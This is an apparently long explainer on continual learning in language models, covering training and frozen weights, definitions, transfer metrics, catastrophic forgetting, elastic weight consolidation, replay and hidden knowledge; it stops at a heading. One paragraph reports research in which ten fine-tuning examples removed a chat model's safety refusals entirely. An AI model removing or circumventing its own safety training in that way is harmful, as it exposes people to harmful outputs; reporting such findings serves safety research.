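# Continual learning and long-horizon zero-shot ability: whether advanced AI needs them, why they are hard, and who is working on them

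## How language models are trained and then frozen, and the argument at issue

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn during a training phase that lasts weeks or months, and stop learning once their developers release them. A released model handles each new task using what it learned in training and the text supplied with the request. Researchers disagree about how capable such a model can become. Some think that much more capable AI will need two further abilities. One is continual learning, which means improving from a stream of experience while keeping earlier abilities and the capacity to learn more. The other is long-horizon zero-shot ability, which means carrying out a task that has many dependent steps, or that would take a skilled person hours or more, without having been trained on that task or given worked examples of it.

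### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and current models have billions of weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the weights to do arithmetic on the tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that the weights start out random. The first predictions are therefore worthless.

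Training improves a language model by reducing its prediction error. The loss measures how wrong a prediction was, and is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50 percent, the loss is about 0.7; at 1 percent, it is about 4.6. Gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The update is w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where w is a weight, L is the average loss over a batch of text, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

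After many such steps, the model's knowledge is spread across its weights rather than stored in a separate list of facts that a developer could add to. A step that teaches something new can change weights that older abilities depend on. This causes catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities under new training.

### From pretraining to release

Companies publish little about how they train their best models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of models along with the finished weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The larger model has 32 billion weights, and its training followed the usual order.

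Pretraining came first and took most of the time. The model learned to predict the next token over 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. This took nearly 700,000 gradient steps, each on a batch of about 8 million tokens. The learning rate rose briefly at the start and then fell to about a tenth of its peak, so the weights were changing less by the end of the run. The team then did "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's mathematics, coding and question answering. Another 100 billion tokens followed, including many long documents, so that the model could handle longer inputs. The three stages took about 47 days in total.

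A model at this stage continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant until post-training turns it into a good one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers train it further on examples of good responses. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, these included long written-out chains of thought. In preference tuning, they give the model pairs of responses and adjust its weights to favour the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the goal as maximising the expected value of r(o), where o is an output that the model produces for a question and r is its reward. The reward can come from a second model that has learned to imitate human preferences, or from a rule that checks the output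 against a known answer. Rules suit mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

Post-training took Ettinger and colleagues about nine days, partly because they ran some stages several times with different settings. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, which comes to $2.75 million at two dollars per processor-hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading commercial system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with pretraining on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion text tokens. The order of the stages is the same, though. Anthropic (2026) describes its recent Claude models as pretrained on large, diverse datasets and then substantially post-trained.

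Developers fix a model's weights at release, but they may keep training a copy. The Olmo team, for example, continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days after the first release. It released the result as a separate model, Olmo 3.1, and left the original's weights unchanged. Commercial developers also revise their models after release, often by fine-tuning them further on newer data. A *frozen model* is therefore one whose weights do not change while people are using it, though its developer may replace it within weeks. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a survey essay, likens these release cycles to software updates and observes that nobody yet ships a model whose weights update continuously from user data at scale. Research prototypes do depart from this pattern. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan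 and colleagues in which a language model repairs a deliberately broken version of itself by adjusting its own weights.

### What happens when someone uses a frozen model

When a user sends a message, the network processes the text, computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights do not change during this process, so any information the model did not absorb in training has to be in the text it is processing. For instance, Claude Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so the model has information about later events only if a person or a program adds it to the text.

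A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of a million tokens for the company's flagship models, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The window holds the operator's standing instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, and the user's latest message. A conversation seems continuous because the chat program resends all of this text at every turn and the model processes it again.

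Suppose a bookkeeper works for a firm whose financial year starts in April. On Tuesday she asks an AI assistant to total the first-quarter sales, and it adds up January to March. She corrects it. It redoes the sum for April to June and gets the quarters right for the rest of that conversation. On Thursday she opens a new conversation, makes the same request, and gets January to March again, so she repeats the correction.

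On Tuesday her correction was part of the transcript, and every later answer took it into account, but Thursday's transcript starts empty. The weights and the request are the same as before, so the likely answers are too, apart from randomness in picking tokens. Her second correction will also be lost when the conversation ends.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured the same thing in a business setting. They ran AI agents, which are models with tools to act on a user's behalf, through 97 simulated bank customer requests, four times each. Agents that kept no record of earlier attempts succeeded about as often on the fourth attempt as on the first. Tablan and colleagues write that many organisations cannot afford to keep retraining the model, so their agents get no better at the job while in use.

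Assistants today often address the bookkeeper's problem by adding saved information to the context window. In Anthropic's version, Claude might write a note on Tuesday ("financial year starts in April"), which the product inserts into the input ahead of the bookkeeper's first message on Thursday. ChatGPT's memory does something similar on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads past chats and condenses them into context for new ones. In both cases the product retains information, but the model's weights don't change.

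Her correction might also affect the weights of a later model. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs* states that the company may use chats to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. If hers do, Tuesday's conversation could become a few lines among the trillions of tokens in that model's training data, though they might not change how it interprets "first quarter".

### Other ways to adapt a model

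In-context learning means adapting to information in the current input without any change to the model's weights. The corrected sums later on Tuesday were one example. Another is when a model is given three invoices in an unusual format and writes a fourth to match. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated this ability in 2020.

In retrieval, a search program automatically searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and places them in the context window before the model answers. The bank agents in Tablan and colleagues' study used retrieval to search about 700 policy documents for the rules they needed. A chatbot that searches the web before answering also uses retrieval.

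Making an adapter involves training, but only of new weights. The common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter for it, with B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, holds about 65,000. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

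Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a larger model, but it can be the student itself with extra information in its context window. People also use the term more loosely for training the student on text that the teacher has written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this successfully with as few as 1,000 examples.

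Zero-shot ability is the ability to do a task without being trained on it or shown worked examples. The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives MuZero as an example of a system that lacks this ability. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, can play 57 Atari video games but could not play a 58th without training on it. Language models are much more flexible, and people routinely ask them to do things nobody trained them to do. How well they handle tasks that are both new and long is a separate question.

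### The argument in four claims

Several lines of thought about frozen models come together in an argument with four parts:

1. Advanced AI requires self-updating and long-horizon zero-shot ability. Self-updating is continual learning in which the system itself, and not its developers, turns its experience into lasting changes.
2. Both abilities are technically hard to achieve.
3. Companies earn more from models that are reproducible and efficient. A reproducible model is a fixed, versioned one, whose behaviour a customer can test once and rely on afterwards.
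4. So little serious research effort will go into the two abilities.

If all four are true, advanced AI will require research that the best-funded laboratories have little reason to do. The argument combines claims from different people, some of whom accept one part and reject another.

The best-known argument that AI needs continual learning comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called its absence "a huge bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Much like the bookkeeper, he complained that a model does not improve with feedback as a human employee does. "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box,"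 he wrote in a passage reprinted by the newsletter Interconnects. According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, continual learning frequently tops the list when people ask researchers what is missing. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, disagrees. He objects to the aim of making language models more like humans, and expects continued scaling of present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

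A somewhat different group of people is concerned about unfamiliar tasks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was talking about learning in general, but his remark is relevant to long zero-shot tasks because they depend on applying existing knowledge to new situations.

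Insiders disagree about how hard continual learning is. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting what it already knew. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

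The commercial claim has support from people who work on deployment. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the main drawback of updating a released model as the loss of its certification, since every test report and outside sign-off refers to one specific set of weights. This is evidence about the costs of running a model, and it does not by itself show that companies earn more from fixed models.

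People state the prediction that laboratories will neglect continual learning outright less often than the rest of the argument. Patel (2025) came close in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that laboratories were building skills into models before release, with the help of "an entire supply chain of companies" that make practice environments for using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and argued that nobody would bother with this if a humanlike learner were close. But he expected that in 2026 the laboratories would release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as real progress.

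## What it means for a model to keep learning

Patel expected laboratories to release something they called continual learning. Researchers define the term in more than one way, so whether such a product qualifies depends on the definition. Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability "to keep improving throughout its existence". That definition doesn't mention that new learning can cause forgetting, or that years of learning can leave a network less able to learn.

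### Learning task B without losing task A

The classical definition focuses on the first danger. In the version given in *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026), tasks arrive one at a time, each with its own data and loss. At task k, the model trains on that task's data, and the goal is to keep the total loss L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ low with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Without that restriction, a developer could mix all the data together and train as usual.

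An experiment in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) shows how much the order of training examples matters. A small network was trained on 20 tasks, each to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The network reached 83 percent accuracy after one pass through the data when examples from all the tasks were shuffled together, but 53 percent when the tasks came one after another.

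Hou and colleagues point out that the classical setting also assumes that learning happens in a training stage before release, that the resulting ability is stored in the weights, and that gradient descent on supplied data produces it. A chatbot that saves notes about its users breaks all three assumptions. So the classical definition was written for a different kind of system, which leaves open whether the chatbot is learning.

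### Growing competence as the world changes

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Anne Harrington and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, define continual learning more broadly, as "increasing competence as the world changes", and distinguish four kinds of change.

The first kind of change is a new domain, which Harrington and colleagues call change in space. Their test model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then questions about biology, with 500 training examples for each. This is the classical continual learning problem. The other kinds of change happen over time, while the task stays the same.

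Slow drift is one of these. The team trained a model on companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, to predict whether the share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after filing. Some links between a company's wording and its prospects last for many years, while others disappear when the market changes, as it did with Covid. A good learner keeps the lasting patterns and ignores those specific to one year.

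A learner also has to replace facts that have changed while leaving the others alone. Harrington and colleagues call the failure to do so "catastrophic memorizing". The team collected both kinds of facts by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026.

The last kind of change comes from the agent's own actions. In one email task, the agent creates a label, renames it, and then applies the renamed label to a message. The third step is possible only because the first two changed the mailbox. Recommendation systems change their own environment on a larger scale. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) notes that a system that keeps suggesting the same sort of content changes what its users like, and then learns from their altered behaviour. The paper also lists a kind of change that the Berkeley team leaves out, in which goals shift while the world stays the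 same, for example when regulators add a safety rule.

The two definitions differ on changed facts. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm moves the start of its financial year from April to January. An assistant that keeps using April is wrong, even though it has forgotten nothing. If a test based on the classical definition still marked the old answers correct, it would count the right new answer as forgetting. The Berkeley definition handles this better and suits models in use. It also makes the problem harder, since none of the eight methods the team compared worked well for every kind of change.

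A fair test of "increasing competence" compares a model with the same model at the same date without the learning, rather than with its own earlier score. If the world changes quickly, a model may have to learn a great deal just to keep its score level. Some recent tests make this kind of comparison. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports a gain that separates what a system learned during the test from what it could already do.

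### Measuring what a model gains and loses

Most measurements of continual learning start from a table of accuracies, usually called R. The entry R(i, j) is the model's accuracy on task j after it has finished training on task i. Row 0 holds its accuracies before any of this training. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (row 0) | 50 | 40 | 50 |
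| After task 1 | 80 | 46 | 52 |
| After task 2 | 68 | 70 | 54 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 65 | 75 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as

BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to T − 1.

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy across all tasks except the last, measured from just after training on each task to the end of the sequence. In the example, accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on task 1 and from 70% to 65% on task 2, so backward transfer is (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5 percentage points. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting, while a positive value means that training on later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones.

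Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the model has not trained on yet:

FWT = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σ [R(i − 1, i) − R(0, i)], summed over i = 2 to T.

The model scored 40 on task 2 before any training and 46 just before training on that task. For task 3, the corresponding scores were 50 and 54. Forward transfer is the average gain, (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 points. These are zero-shot scores because the model has not yet trained on the task being tested. Lampinen's essay illustrates both kinds of transfer with a mathematician who learns a new concept faster because of the hundreds already learned, and who may understand the old ones better afterwards.

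Row 0 depends on the choice of starting model. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a network with random weights, while Harrington and colleagues used the pretrained model. The pretrained model makes more sense for language models, because with random weights as the baseline, nearly everything the model learned in pretraining would count as forward transfer.

Each of these numbers can mislead on its own. A frozen model has the same accuracies in every row, so its backward transfer is zero, which means no forgetting. But in the example its final average accuracy would be 46.7 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for the model that learned and forgot. Papers also use different formulas under the same names. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of malware detection, calculates forward transfer by averaging the raw accuracies on tasks not yet trained, without subtracting the starting accuracy. That formula gives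 a forward transfer of 50.7 in the example instead of 5.

A subtler problem is that accuracy counts only right and wrong answers. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) describes two image classifiers that both mislabel the same picture after further training. One still gives the correct label a probability of 48 percent, just below its first choice, while the other gives it 5 percent. R is the same for both, though the first has retained far more of what it had learned.

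### Self-updating

All of this could describe a model whose developers teach it. The developers notice that the model is out of date, gather data, choose a training method and check the result. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe current AI this way, with learning "outsourced" to human experts. They also note that models trained on fixed collections of data have no built-in way to decide what data would be useful next. They propose adding a controller that would switch the system between learning by observation and learning by action, and would filter its data.

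A self-updating system does the developers' work itself, and a fully self-updating one also decides what to learn and when. Prototypes differ in how much of this they do.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a model that writes its own training examples and can also write settings for the update. With this method, the model's accuracy on questions about passages no longer in its input rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. The researchers chose those passages. In *ALAS* (2025), an agent chooses its own material within a given field, such as the features added to the Python programming language after the model's training data ended. The agent plans topics, gathers information, fine-tunes the model, tests it, and uses the results to plan the next round.

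The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) comes closer still. It works by "day", and at "night" it reads a record of its practice tasks, can test candidate edits to its own weights, and finishes with either an edit or no change. It can therefore decline to learn, unlike a pipeline that trains on whatever data comes in. However, the surrounding program still schedules the nights and supplies the practice tasks.

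### Hard cases

Whether something counts as a continual learner often depends on what we count as part of it. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) formalises this by defining continual learning relative to a basis, a set of fixed behaviours that might contain every possible setting of a network's weights. An agent learns by switching between members of the set in response to experience, and it is a continual learner if it never settles on one for good. The same agent can therefore be a continual learner relative to one basis but not another.

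This definition is precise about whether an agent stops changing, but it doesn't require the changes to be useful. An agent that cycled through weight settings forever, to no purpose, would satisfy it. So a system should also have to show that its lasting changes make it better at something without ruining its other abilities.

If a chatbot's weights are fixed at release, the model alone is not a continual learner, but the model together with its stored notes can be. If Tuesday's note about the April start gives the bookkeeper the right total on Thursday, experience has produced a lasting improvement. If the model also decided to write the note, this is a modest case of self-updating. Hou and colleagues use persistence to distinguish learning from extra computation that improves one answer and leaves no trace. By that test, the corrected sums later on Tuesday showed only temporary learning.

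An agent that learns by writing notes can still fail the other half of the definition, because it can lose what it learned earlier. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested agents that revise their own instructions and notes while the weights stay frozen. One agent practised on requests with missing details, which it had to ask the user for, and its accuracy on these requests rose by 15.5 points. It then practised on complete requests, where needless questions lowered its score, and its accuracy on the incomplete ones fell by 13 points. The paper's term for such agents, "incomplete continual learners", seems right.

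It is less obvious whether a model keeps learning if its maker retrains it every month. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* imagines Anthropic collecting successful sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, and training each month's new model on them. The post argues that this isn't continual learning because it improves the model's general picture of the world but not its grasp of the current situation. That argument isn't decisive, since stored notes could provide some of that grasp. Behdin and colleagues have a better criterion. They accept periodic retraining as genuine continual adaptation if the system triggers it itself, but observe that people usually run it from outside.

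On that view, the monthly series of models can learn continually if each version builds on the last and keeps its abilities, even though no single version updates itself. If the maker starts from random weights each month, even the series hardly qualifies, because nothing passes from one model to the next except through the data.

Giving each customer a separate adapter is continual learning only if the adapters keep training. A company that fine-tunes an adapter once on a law firm's documents has customised a model. If the adapter goes on learning from the firm's work, it is a continual learner for that firm, and one should test whether it forgets what it learned from the firm earlier. Training one customer's adapter can't overwrite another's, but it doesn't improve it either. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's digit experiment, a separate network for each task had a backward transfer of zero and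 an average accuracy of 56 percent. Their own method, which shared one network across tasks and kept some old examples, reached 86 percent. The comparison somewhat favours sharing, because each separate network had only a twentieth as many hidden units as the shared one.

Recommenders updated every hour are the clearest existing examples of continual learning in use. Behdin and colleagues describe a similar system, Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect data on which suggestions people accept, update the model, and release it again in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The acceptance rate rose 28 percent after the switch to this method, although acceptance rates alone can't show whether the model kept its rarer skills. The system is not fully self-updating, because its developers set up the cycle and decided in advance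 that the model should learn from acceptance.

The hardest case to classify is a model that helps train its successor. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) classifies systems by which model writes the update. It does not count a system running on GPT-3.5 Turbo as self-evolving when GPT-4o guides the changes, because GPT-4o is a separate, fixed model. By the same reasoning, a model that writes training data or code for a new model is doing automated AI development, since its own weights stay the same and its own experience may play no part. The process would become self-updating if the successor started from the old model's weights and the old model chose which of its own experiences to train on, because the two versions would then be stages of one learner.

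### What self-updating requires

A system that updates itself has to do several things that developers now do for it. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) give the core requirements in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*: a lasting agent must retain useful knowledge, stay able to learn, transfer and revise what it knows, and do all this within stated resource limits. Choosing what to learn adds some steps before these. The bookkeeper's assistant would need to do all of the following.

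1. It has to notice that something is worth learning. "Our year starts in April" will matter again, and "make this column wider" probably won't. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, argues that as experience accumulates, judging the value of each piece becomes a bigger challenge than collecting more.

2. It needs a trustworthy signal of what is right. Users make mistakes, and some may mislead it on purpose. Feedback is also scarce. In training, a model can attempt the same task many times, but *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) studies the more usual situation at work, where the agent gets one live attempt and one piece of feedback before the user moves on. Behdin and colleagues add that feedback may come late or from a faulty sensor, and that with no reward at all their kind of learner has nothing to learn from.

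3. It has to store the lesson so that it can use it later. The word "April" does not appear in a request for first-quarter sales, yet the lesson has to affect the answer. *Cortex* (2026) uses the term "memory failure" for a model that can use information in its input but loses the benefit when the information is gone. One can measure this as the difference between the two scores.

4. It has to revise what is outdated. When the firm moves its year to January, the April rule must go, along with any conclusions the assistant drew from it. Facts that merely resemble it must stay.

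5. It has to keep its old abilities. Learning one firm's calendar should not lead it to assume an April start for every firm, or make it worse at French.

6. It has to stay able to learn. The thousandth correction should take hold as easily as the first. Meinert and colleagues treat the gradual loss of this capacity, known as loss of plasticity, as a separate failure from forgetting, and an agent can avoid either one while suffering from the other.

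7. It has to do all this at bearable cost. Chen and colleagues call retraining a language model after every session "prohibitively expensive". Replaying all past experience, or keeping a separate model for every task, protects old abilities at the price of storage and computation that keep growing.

These requirements conflict. An assistant that refused all updates would meet the fifth requirement but fail most of the others. If it accepted every correction, it would learn quickly and be easy to corrupt. Meinert and colleagues give a longer list of ten desirable properties, including planning and active sensing, and they know of no published evaluation in which a single agent showed all ten.

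## Why new learning damages old knowledge and the ability to learn

A system that updates itself has to keep its old abilities and stay able to learn new ones, and gradient descent can damage both. The damage to old abilities has the simpler cause and occurs even in a model with two weights.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model has weights w = (w₁, w₂) and, for an input x = (x₁, x₂), predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss is half the squared error, so each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

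Δw = −η · (prediction − target) · x.

Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. The weights (1, 1) fit it exactly. Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 3. The model predicts 1 for this input, which is too low, so training on B raises w₁. It doesn't change w₂, because the second entry of B's input is zero. The final weights (3, 1) fit B exactly, but the prediction for A has risen from 2 to 4.

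The model could do both tasks with the weights (3, −1), which give 3 for B and 3 − 1 = 2 for A. Training on B alone does not find these weights because B's loss is zero whenever w₁ is 3, regardless of w₂, and gradient descent stops at the first such point it reaches.

One step on B changes the prediction for A by

−η · (error on B) · (x_A · x_B).

The damage therefore depends on the overlap between the two inputs, x_A · x_B, which is 1 here. If the inputs are orthogonal, so that this product is zero, training on B doesn't change the prediction for A. For example, if B's input were (1, −1) with target 2, training would move the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0), and the prediction for A would still be 2.

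For small steps, roughly the same formula holds in a neural network, with each input replaced by the gradient of the model's output on that input. Similar requests tend to have overlapping gradients. The bookkeeper's request for first-quarter sales closely resembles one from a firm whose year starts in January, so an update that teaches the model her calendar could easily make its answer to the other firm wrong.

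### Penalising changes to important weights

One family of remedies adds a term to the loss that discourages harmful changes. The best-known member is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017. When a model that has learned task A trains on task B, EWC minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)², summed over all weights i.

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A. EWC estimates it with the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions on A change when that weight changes.

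In the example, let λ and both importances equal 1. The loss is then ½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)². The best w₁ is 2, halfway between the value that fits B and the old value, and w₂ stays at 1. At (2, 1) the model predicts 3 for A and 2 for B, so each task is off by 1. A stronger penalty only shifts error from A to B. With λ = 3, A is off by 0.5 and B by 1.5, and the two errors add up to 2 at any penalty strength.

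EWC correctly gives both weights equal importance, since task A's prediction responds equally to each, but it penalizes changes to each weight separately. Task A fixes only the sum of the weights, so raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 2 would leave its prediction unchanged. A penalty that accounted for how the weights act together would lead to (3, −1). But a model with a billion weights has about a billion billion such interactions, far too many to store.

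### Replay

Replay puts A's example back into the training data, so the loss becomes ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + ½(w₁ − 3)². With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1), as it would on B alone. The prediction for A is now too high, so A's example pushes both weights down while B's pushes w₁ up. The next two steps move the weights to (2, 0.5) and (2.25, 0.25), and with further training they approach (3, −1).

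The brain may use a similar method. According to one theory, which Andrew Lampinen describes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, and the cortex then learns them slowly, interleaved with other experience.

Replay requires access to old data, which for a language model may be enormous or belong to someone else. It also takes extra computation to process old examples along with new ones. Language models can get around the first problem by generating text that resembles their own training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this on a small model that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000, one after another. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill. The model kept all its skills when the team froze a copy of it before each new task, sampled examples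 of the old tasks from that copy, and included them in the training.

The team also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Fine-tuning alone lowered the model's scores on science and general knowledge. The team then had the original model write text from only the marker that opens a document, and penalised the new model for assigning different probabilities to that text than the original did. This prevented almost all of the drop in scores. But a fact the original model seldom writes about may never appear in the samples, and so gets little direct protection.

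In another experiment, the team taught mathematics to a model pretrained on general text. The model learned less and forgot more with a low-rank adapter than with full fine-tuning.

### Separate parameters for each task

A third approach gives each task its own weights. The two-weight model could keep (1, 1) for task A and store (3, 1) for task B, and both answers would be right. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Progressive networks freeze everything learned so far and add a new subnetwork for each task. PackNet keeps one network, prunes it, and uses masks to select the weights for each task.

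Progressive networks keep growing, while a network of fixed size eventually runs out of spare weights. The system also has to know which task it is facing to choose the right weights. Bell and colleagues note that many academic tests supply this information, whereas a deployed system may have to recognise entirely new tasks by itself. Separating weights by task also limits how much one task can help another.

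### What a perfect learner would have to remember

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what avoiding forgetting altogether would require. For each task, they start from the set of acceptable weight settings, such as those that keep the error below some threshold. A continual learner is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks from a permitted collection, its weights after each task are acceptable for all the tasks so far.

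In the two-weight model, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 solves task A, and every point where w₁ = 3 solves task B. An optimal learner must reach the point where the lines cross. If it remembers only the point (1, 1) from task A, it cannot find the crossing, because many different lines pass through (1, 1). It has to remember task A's whole line, since the next task could require any point on it.

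This is the idea behind their memory theorem. Under fairly general conditions, an optimal learner needs "perfect memory", meaning it can reconstruct every solution that works for all the tasks so far, or at least one from each group of solutions that are equivalent on every permitted task. It doesn't have to store all its raw data. In this example, three numbers, the two entries of A's input and its target, are enough to describe the line.

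Their other theorem is that finding weights that suit every task is computationally at least as hard as deciding whether two sets of acceptable weights overlap. The paper shows that for some families of sets this makes optimal continual learning NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The computational result has less bearing on practice than its name suggests. The paper illustrates it with a linear model whose errors must stay within a fixed bound, but this example is doubtful. Such bounds are linear inequalities, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time, provided the learner has kept the list. Neural networks are harder, but this is also true outside continual learning. Fitting even a tiny network perfectly to a single dataset is NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient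 descent trains useful networks.

The memory theorem is more helpful because it suggests why replay has tended to beat penalties in experiments. Stored examples describe the set of acceptable weights fairly well, while a penalty assumes a shape for that set. EWC assumes a bowl centred on the old weights, but in the example the set was a line. The theorem does not rule out useful continual learning, because it requires acceptable results on every permitted sequence of tasks, without exception. Real tasks have a lot in common, and most users would accept an assistant that occasionally forgot something minor.

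### Knowledge that is hidden but not lost

When the two-weight model reaches (3, 1), its weights hold no record that A's target was 2. But larger networks can stop giving an answer while still storing the information needed to produce it.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. To find out whether the facts were gone, the team briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent, or to 96 percent when they did this at the end of the new training. The retraining data did not contain the tested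 answers, so the model must have kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the task.

A model can lose and regain the effects of safety training in the same way. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its score for resisting harmful requests dropped from 100 percent to 0. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99 percent.

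Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that hidden facts can even come back without any retraining on old material. Their experiment also used invented biographies. To simplify a little, a model was first trained on one group of people who live in French towns and another who live in Japanese towns, and then on new people who all live in Japan. Its recall of the French towns collapsed early on, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined for good.

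The team traced this to a shift that all the old facts undergo together. In their simplified model, the internal representation h of each old fact moves during training according to

dh/dt ≈ −α · δ,

where δ is the average error gradient over the new facts and α is the overlap between the inputs. Overlap causes the damage here as it did in the two-weight model. Early in training, nearly every error calls for the same correction, towards Japanese towns, so every representation moves in that direction. The French facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the output layer now favours Japanese answers.

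The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This does no harm while the model is still wrong about the new people, but once it has learned where each of them lives, the shrinking makes its answers worse. Training then reverses the shift, and the French towns become readable again. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline.

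A single accuracy score cannot show whether a model has lost a fact or only lost access to it. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but lost access is much easier to repair. Zheng and colleagues found that keeping the network's bottom layers fixed during new training raised accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent. The other methods they tried that used no stored data reached at most 22 percent. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update.

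### Losing the ability to learn

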